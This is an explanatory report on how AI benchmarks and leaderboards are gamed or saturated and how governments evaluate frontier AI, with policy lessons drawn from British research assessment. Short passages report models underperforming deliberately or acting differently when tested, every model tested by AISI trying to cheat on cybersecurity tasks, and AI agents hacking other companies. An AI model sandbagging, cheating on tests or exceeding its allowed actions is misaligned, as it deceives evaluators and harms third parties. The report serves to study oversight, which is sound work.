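On a test of 100 tasks, a score of 95% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so a rival model's score of 97% is weak evidence that the rival is better.

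Chatbot Arena, an influential leaderboard that began in 2023, uses votes instead. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The organisers convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A model with a 50-point lead should therefore win about 57% of the votes.

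### Test items in the training data

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where many benchmarks are published with their answers. If a model has seen the test items in training, the benchmark is contaminated. Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the items and can solve a share a of the others. Its score is then

c + (1 − c) × a

A model that can solve 60% of the tasks and has memorised a tenth of the answers will score 64%. The memorisation can be unintentional, since developers do not read everything they train on.

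Testers can check for contamination by giving a model a new test, but a lower score is hard to interpret. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that models that do well on existing reasoning benchmarks often do worse on a newer, more challenging one in the same field. Contamination may have inflated the old scores, or the new questions may just be harder. To distinguish these explanations, testers need new questions that are as difficult as the old ones.

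### Testing many versions in private

A developer finishing a model usually has several versions to choose from. If it can enter them all in a leaderboard anonymously and publish only the best result, part of that result will be luck. Universities have their own reviewers grade papers before submitting them to the REF, but they can't see the panel's grades and then withdraw the weaker papers.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let companies do this. The researchers analysed 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, and sampled the site in early 2025 to look for anonymous models. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten over three months, and academic laboratories tested none.

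The team then entered some models of its own. Two identical copies of a small model received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can choose which copy to publish benefits from that error.

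The larger disagreement is about how much a developer can gain. If N versions have ratings that vary independently around the same average with a standard deviation of σ, the best of them will exceed the average by about

σ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Singh and colleagues report in their main text that 20 versions raised the best rating by about 50 points in a simulation, though a summary in the same paper gives 100 points for ten. LMArena calculated a gain of only about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes. The table shows the spread that each side's figure implies, using the 50-point version of the simulation.

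| Versions tested | m(N) | Gain if σ = 5 (LMArena) | Gain if σ = 27 (simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 points | 15 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 42 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9 | 50 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 54 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 61 |

With 3,000 votes, chance alone would produce a spread of about 5 points. A spread of 27 would require real differences between the versions, and LMArena complained that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck but not those differences. If one version really is better, choosing it improves the product, at least for the kind of people who vote on Chatbot Arena. Choosing it is gaming only to the extent that those voters want something different from other users.

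Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. But LMArena did not dispute the count of 27. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed.

The researchers wanted LMArena to publish every score and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the resulting rating as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. A developer can avoid the mark by stopping at ten, much as British departments stayed just below the case-study thresholds. Even with the fresh votes, about half of the boost from luck remains if the rating also counts 2,000 earlier votes that helped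 the version get selected.

More recent work suggests that many rankings would be unreliable even without private testing. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages accuracy on six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically significant, so hidden selection could change that result for only the other three. One of those three leads would no longer be significant if the developer had privately tried as few as three versions.

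They also showed that a simple correction for the number of versions does not work, because versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Testing 27 of them therefore leaves less room for luck than testing 27 unrelated models, and in their illustrations it required the same correction as testing 5 to 19 independent ones. An outsider doesn't know how many versions there were or how similar they were.

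### Setups that suit one developer's model

The harness can affect a score as much as the model does. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. A player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained why the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model had done badly on the benchmark. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

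ARC Prize first defended the standard harness as the fair way to compare developers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September it began to report results with both the standard harness and OpenAI's settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings.

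The choice can also reverse a ranking. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 81.2% to 70.3% on the standard harness. In ARC Prize's main results table, which includes runs with developers' own settings, GPT-6.2 Astra leads 100% to 97.7%.

Both figures are correct. The higher score is a better guide to what customers get, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in its products, while the standard score is a better comparison of models under equal conditions. A developer who built a harness that helped only on the test would be closer to gaming. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a borderline case, a system from the company Poetiq that had a language model write a program for each ARC puzzle, run it, fix the errors and combine several attempts. Poetiq conceded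 that this solver was specialised, but said that the broader system behind it was meant for general use.

### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can mislead people with accurate scores by choosing which ones to show. Suppose two equally good models are tested on ten benchmarks and chance decides which does better on each. Each model will lead on about five, so each developer can publish only the results in which its own model wins.

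OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with a list of achievements that includes the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize published the 62.7% score the same day, so anyone who looked could find it. When GPT-6.2 followed in November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, called its launch charts "somewhat selected" to flatter it. Some showed only OpenAI's models.

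Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR describes how it checked GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance.

### Tests that wear out through real progress

Saturation can look like gaming on a leaderboard, because in both cases scores are close to the maximum and the test no longer separates the best models. They differ in whether the models have become more capable, but evaluators have to replace the test in either case.

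Three recent benchmarks show how quickly this can happen. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 solved 3% of the benchmark's visual puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that the best models scored below 1% when the benchmark's games launched. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported the latest.

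| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 37.6% (December 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Under 1% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 81.2% |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | About 21% (models from September 2026) | 41.3% |

ARC-AGI-2 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in 18 months. The best score on the Remote Labor Index still leaves room for improvement, but it has risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

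Memorised answers can't explain most of the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-2. The organisers report leading scores only on unpublished tasks, and keep one set completely private for their competition (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The winning score on that private set was 24% in 2025, and Faisal reports that it was 91.25% a year later.

Developers can still train a model on the same type of puzzle when the test tasks are hidden. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. A narrowly specialized model can solve a good part of the test, so a high score is weaker evidence of general reasoning than the test's designers had hoped.

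Results outside benchmarks help settle whether progress is real. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but the answers were already known, so a model could in principle have memorised them. There was no known proof of the Riemann hypothesis to memorise before Levent Alpöge proved it in 2026 by working with Claude.

Saturation is common among both older and newer tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar et al., 2026) used an index of how tightly the top models' scores clustered to assess 60 widely used benchmarks. According to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, including 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old. The difference between the age groups was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, as expected from the formula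 for the standard error, and more frequently cited ones were more saturated. Popular tests may wear out because developers train for them, but older tests have also had more time to collect citations.

### How long a test can last

METR's measure of progress can be used to estimate how long a test will last. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours.

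Suppose a test's longest task takes a person R times as long as its shortest. The test starts to separate models when their time horizon reaches the shortest task, and stops being much use when it reaches the longest. If the horizon doubles every d months, the test lasts

d × log₂(R)

months. With tasks from half an hour to 32 hours, R is 64, which is six doublings, so the test lasts 3.6 × 6 = 21.6 months, or about 22. For a model that has already reached 27 hours, less than one month of that is left. A new 64-fold test for such a model would have to run from 27 hours to about 1,700, or some ten months of full-time work.

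A test that had to last seven years, as recent British assessment cycles have, would need to cover about 23 doublings. The next table shows how this number changes if progress is slower. Its last column assumes a shortest task of 27 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Time horizon doubles every | A 64-fold test lasts | Doublings in seven years | Longest task in a seven-year test |
|---|---|---|---|
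| 3.6 months | 22 months | 23 | About 140,000 working years |
| 7 months | 42 months | 12 | 55 working years |
| 12 months | 72 months | 7 | 1.7 working years |

The first row assumes that the present trend holds, which it may not. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time as seven months, so the rate has already changed once. Progress may also be slower in other fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models on the results. But even with a yearly doubling, a test meant to last seven years would need tasks that take a person well over a year.

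Time spent building a test also uses up part of its useful life. If designers choose tasks to suit today's best models and then take six months to write and check them, a test that would have lasted 22 months has about 16 left when it opens.

### Hidden tasks

Test designers most often guard against contamination by keeping some tasks secret. ARC Prize publishes practice games for ARC-AGI-3 but scores models on hidden ones. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. Exposure to the public games could explain the gap, but those games may also be easier.

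Evaluators have the most difficulty keeping tasks secret when they test the most important models. To test a commercial model, an outside organisation usually has to send the tasks to the developer's servers. ARC Prize therefore calls the tasks it uses for these tests "semi-private" and keeps its fully private set for programs that run without an internet connection.

Hidden tasks can keep answers out of the training data, but they don't slow real progress. The private ARC-AGI-2 tasks went from hard to nearly solved in a year. Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from testing many versions of a model, because each private test still returns a score.

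### Fresh tasks

A test's questions can also keep changing. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write new ones every day, so developers cannot memorise the answers in advance. But developers can learn what kinds of questions visitors ask and which answers they prefer.

Singh and colleagues tested how much this helps by training versions of a model on the same amount of data but varying the share from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions scored by an AI judge, not the live leaderboard. The researchers had chosen it because its results correlate at 98.6% with the leaderboard's. That correlation comes from models that mostly had not trained for ArenaHard in this way, so it might not hold for one that had. The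 experiment is good evidence that a developer can train for a test's style without seeing its questions, but it doesn't show how many rating points that would add on the live site.

Access to the data was also uneven. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Private testing adds to the imbalance. When the researchers raised the number of versions they had on the site from one to three, their share of visitors' questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A developer that tests many versions can choose the one with the luckiest score and also collect more data for training its next model.

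### Harder tasks

Only harder tasks can restore a test that models have saturated through real progress. According to its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), METR has been adding harder tasks because most of its original ones took people eight hours or less. It also removed some tasks that turned out to be flawed.

Longer tasks cost more because METR needs people to do them first to find out how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. Fifty 64-hour tasks would take 6,400 hours and, at the current rate of progress, extend the test's life by only 3.6 months, and the next 3.6 months would cost twice as much again.

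Designers can also make a test harder by measuring a different skill, which takes less work if they correctly predict what models will find difficult. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models solved. Six months later, with OpenAI's settings, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize now plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require models to invent new ideas.

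## What the record implies for standing AI evaluation regimes

Evaluating AI has become a permanent job for governments, as assessing research did in Britain after 1986. But a British university that stays out of the REF gets no quality-related funding, while an AI developer that refuses a government test often loses nothing.

### Who evaluates frontier AI in late 2026

| Evaluator | How it gets access | What it can do with the results |
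|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Developers agree | Advise |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Developers agree, or the model is public | Advise and publish |
| US National Security Agency (NSA) | Developers agree | Designate "covered frontier models" |
| EU AI Office | Can demand access | Order changes and impose fines |
| State of California | No right to test | Fine developers that break its reporting rules |
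| Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research | Developers agree, or the model is public | Publish |

AISI, founded in 2023, tests models before release but has no legal power to demand them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in British AI safety rules, including no legal right to test models and no independent checks on developers' safety claims. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has since rejected a law requiring independent testing, arguing that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas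 if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

CAISSI, a center within the US federal standards agency NIST, began as the AI Safety Institute and got its present name this autumn. The US government now calls AI "super intelligence", as Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

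A second American process is classified. In June 2026 the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to build a secret benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

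The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). It can also request a model's source code and appoint independent experts to examine it (European Commission's *Article 92*). Many leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had already signed a voluntary code of practice on meeting the law's requirements (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

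The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it was reported to be investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies, though lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Full enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025 (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*).

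California relies on disclosure. A 2025 law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

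### How AI evaluation differs from research assessment

Britain assesses about 150 universities, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models. Analysts compared how many university submissions fell on each side of a threshold and found that universities were managing their staff numbers. The same comparison would be weak evidence with three AI developers. If each were equally likely to land just above or just below a legal threshold, all three would land below it by chance one time in eight. An evaluator can examine a few companies more closely than 150, but it also depends more on each one's cooperation.

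AI models change within months and AI evaluators can change a test at any time, while research assessment runs on a cycle of years. But the repaired British loopholes had lasted an average of 23 years mainly because it took so long for an official review to propose a remedy that worked, rather than because repairs had to wait for the next round. Faster progress in AI does not make governments agree on remedies any sooner. The AI Act became law in August 2024, and the AI Office had to wait two years for its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

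Secrecy makes outside scrutiny harder. The REF publishes its criteria, its results and the size of each submission, which is how researchers found the bunching. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

When a REF panel grades one university too harshly, others gain the money it loses, but when an evaluator misses a dangerous AI capability, nobody gains anything to offset the harm. Universities also always want a higher grade, whereas an AI company wants its model to score well on programming but badly on a test of whether it can help someone make a chemical weapon.

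Finally, unlike an article read by a panel, a model can respond to being tested. According to CyberScoop, AISI found that every model it tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat. A developer could therefore submit a misleading score even after following every rule.

Because of these differences, each of the following lessons is an inference from research assessment, not an established finding about AI.

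### Report every model and every test

Britain mostly stopped universities from leaving out weaker researchers by requiring them to submit all their research staff. The equivalent rule for AI would require developers to register each model and each formal test in advance, then report every result. On a public leaderboard, this would show how many versions a company had tried before choosing one.

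Full reporting matters even more for dangerous capabilities, because a developer can make a model look safe by trying only a few times. If a model succeeds at a harmful task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt. A developer who makes ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success, and could then truthfully report that the model never managed the task. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator therefore needs to know the number of attempts as well as the result.

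The EU already requires developers to notify it of models that pose systemic risks, according to the European Commission, but the requirement does not cover every version or test.

Such a rule would be harder to enforce on AI developers than on universities. Universities already had staff contracts and payroll records that auditors could check. A training run can produce thousands of intermediate versions, and the developer decides which of them to call a model, much as universities decide who is a researcher. Reporting every version would overwhelm the evaluator. A narrower rule could cover large training runs and any test whose result the developer publishes or gives to a regulator. Employees could help expose unreported runs through the EU's confidential whistleblower channel, which 高 (2026) describes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

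### Replace steps with slopes

Laws on frontier AI often use the amount of computation used to train a model to decide which rules apply. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

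A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the values the model learns in training) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU threshold. With 16 trillion tokens it needs 9.6 × 10²⁴ and falls below. Cutting the data by 6% would barely change what the model can do, but would remove the presumption of systemic risk.

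British universities responded to steps like this by keeping departments just below them. A gradual rule would weaken the incentive. For example, a regulator could require this many days of outside evaluation for any model above 10²⁴ operations:

100 × log₁₀(C ÷ 10²⁴)

| Training operations | Days required, step at 10²⁵ | Days required, gradual rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 0 | 98 |
| 1.02 × 10²⁵ | 100 | 101 |
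| 10²⁶ | 100 | 200 |

Staying below the threshold saves 100 days under the step but only about three under the gradual rule.

The AI Act softens its threshold by letting developers argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk and letting the Commission designate a model below it. The NSA instead uses a secret threshold based on what a model can do. This makes it harder for developers to aim just below the threshold, but they may ask whether a model they are still building would qualify. If they could submit versions at any level of a 100-point scale, seven yes-or-no answers would locate the threshold to within a point.

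Bunching may be a minor problem in AI, though, because the leading developers use far more computing than the EU threshold and could not go below it without giving up their lead. The threshold mainly gives smaller developers a reason to limit their computing. A bigger weakness of a fixed threshold is that it exempts increasingly capable models as training methods improve. Some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, also need a cutoff because they cannot be imposed in part.

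### Keep measuring after release

Before REF 2014, universities hired researchers shortly before the day their staff were counted. REF 2029 makes this less worthwhile by averaging staff numbers over two years.

Many AI evaluations also concentrate on the period just before release. The American order, for instance, provides for up to 30 days of access before a model goes to trusted partners. Afterwards the developer may retrain the model, change its safeguards or connect it to new tools. If the developer makes a significant update every six weeks, the version the government tested is in use for about 12% of the first year.

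Evaluators could instead test the public service on random dates, using ordinary accounts that the developer cannot recognise. Like an average over two years, this would remove the benefit of behaving well only for the scheduled test. It would also catch changes that accidentally made a model more dangerous.

However, the evaluator should act on the worst result it can confirm rather than average the results. A researcher employed for half the period reasonably counts as half a researcher, but 51 safe weeks do not cancel out a week in which a model helped people build weapons. The test before release matters most for open-weight models, because people who have downloaded one can keep using it whatever later tests find.

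### Change the questions but not the purpose

British universities adjusted to each new set of thresholds for case studies, while changing the Czech points system almost every year mainly created uncertainty. These cases suggest that evaluators should keep a test's purpose and main definitions stable, but replace its questions often and keep them hidden from developers.

American evaluators are already trying to keep their questions secret. Scale AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI, worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale withheld the questions because models overfit to widely distributed tests. Scale has tested about 30 models on DualChem, and the best were roughly 67% accurate. NIST has also launched a platform that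 grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026).

Even secret questions need replacing, because models improve until the questions are too easy, and because testing can expose them. The DualChem questions, for example, may already have passed through several companies' servers.

To compare results across versions of a test, an evaluator can give both versions to the same group of models. If these models average 70% on the old version and 50% on the new one, the new version is about 20 points harder, and a model that scores 60% on it would probably have scored about 80% on the old one. This works only if the models had not already learned the old questions and the difference in difficulty is about the same for every model.

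A shared testing tool would also help keep results comparable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use AISI's open-source tool, Inspect.

Stable rules are less valuable in AI evaluation than in research assessment, because an AI developer can often adapt in weeks, while a historian halfway through a book cannot. A fixed list of dangers could also become outdated if models develop capabilities that nobody thought to test. The safest things to keep stable may be broad goals, such as preventing mass casualties, and the way evaluators record results.

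### Adjust the consequences when scores rise

As more British research earned the top grade, the funding council cut what each grade was worth. AI evaluators may face similar pressure. As models improve, more will cross the NSA's threshold, and each could need up to 30 days of review. The agency would then have to hire more evaluators, shorten its reviews or raise the threshold.

Raising the threshold would resemble the British practice of funding only the highest grades, but it could be dangerous. The REF divides a fixed budget, so it makes sense to judge universities relative to one another. But a model that can break into a hospital's network is no safer when 20 other models can do it too.

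There are better reasons to adjust. If hospitals fix the weaknesses that a test measures, a model that passes it is less alarming. The spread of open models is another reason. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, restricting a closed one prevents less harm, though the overall danger may be greater. Evaluators should therefore explain any change by citing evidence about harm rather than the number of models that fail.

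Some consequences adjust automatically to a company's size. The EU's maximum fine is €15 million for a company with turnover of up to €500 million. Above that it is 3% of turnover, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The percentage doesn't account for the damage the company's model could do.

### Pay for expert judgement

Britain kept paying experts to read research instead of adopting a citation formula. Citation counts agreed well with the panels' judgments in a few subjects, but nobody had tested whether they would still agree if funding depended on citations. By analogy, a benchmark that matches expert opinion today may stop doing so once a model's release depends on it.

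Experts are expensive, and the EU's evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That may be less of a shortage than it sounds. Academic panel members spent about 500,000 hours on REF 2014, or 83,000 a year over the six-year cycle. If each of the 36 works 1,600 hours a year, the unit has about 58,000 hours a year. But it has to evaluate models that change constantly, and it will spend some of its hours on other work.

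Some questions also require experiments with people. CAISSI has asked for comments on draft practices for measuring uplift, the help that a model gives someone beyond what they could already do (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). A study can randomly give one group a model and compare its success rate with that of a group without one. The standard error of the difference is

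√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of people in each group. Suppose 30% succeed with the model and 20% without it. With 50 people in each group, the standard error is 8.6 points, so the 10-point difference could easily be chance. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 410 people per group. Such a study may take longer than a 30-day review allows.

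Peer review is also more limited for AI models than for research. A historian can usually tell whether a colleague's book is original, but an expert may not foresee what a model can do, especially if it can answer questions the expert can't. Experts may therefore be most useful for designing the tests, looking for ways to defeat a model's safeguards and judging how much risk a result implies.

### Watch the ways around each new rule

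New rules in research assessment often replaced one kind of gaming with another. After Britain required universities to submit all research staff, some moved academics to teaching-only contracts. Norway changed its formula to encourage collaboration, but the change also rewarded authors for adding each other's names to papers.

Before adopting a rule, an AI regulator could list the easiest ways to get around it and start collecting the records needed to detect them.

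| New rule | Possible way around it | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Use a model inside the company for longer | Logs of internal use |
| Regulate models above a computing threshold | Build on an existing model with a smaller training run | Computing records for both runs |
| Regulate large companies | Put the model in a small subsidiary | Accounts of the whole group |
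| Report all formal tests | Call some of them debugging | Logs of everything the model ran |

California has already blocked the third route by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates. The second is partly open in the EU. Under guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. That creates another threshold that companies can stay below. British MPs are worried about the first route and included controls on internal use and training among their ten gaps.

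Researchers could tell that late hiring had fallen before REF 2021 because they had staff records going back to 2004. A regulator that starts collecting logs only after a rule takes effect cannot know how developers behaved before.

Even then, it would have less evidence than researchers who study universities. AI developers keep their own logs and could describe the same activity differently, because they have no equivalent of HESA's standard staff records. The AI Office can demand this information, but AISI cannot. Britain is considering how companies might report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Such reports would at least reveal some failures that testing missed.

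### Separate the assessor from the assessed

British universities decide which of their staff count as researchers, subject to the funding bodies' approval, and most researchers on REF panels come from the subjects they grade. AI developers have even more control, because they run many of the safety tests on their own models. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risks, and the AI Office can then check their work.

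An outside evaluator can have conflicts of interest too. Scale, which helped the US government build DualChem, also works for private companies, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. That does not mean Meta has seen DualChem's questions, but an evaluator without such ties would not have to prove that an AI company hadn't seen them. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free computing credits from them.

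The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises a different overlap. Under the American order, the NSA both helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They already work on classified projects and do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The paper accepts that adding these assessors would take more time and money.

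An evaluator that is independent of companies can still face pressure from governments. CAISI's job includes both testing models and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. AISI went 17 days without access to new models because of a government's request, not the developers' decision. A legal right of access would make an evaluator less exposed to such pressure, but Britain could struggle to enforce that right against companies based in the United States.

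Assessors kept completely separate from developers could lack the knowledge they need. REF panels could be drawn from thousands of academics, and Italy's new hiring rules require most committee members to be chosen by lot from other universities. Far fewer people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or may want to. A regulator could bar them from judging a former employer for a few years, but if this excluded most qualified people, the remaining assessors might have to rely on the developer to explain its own model.
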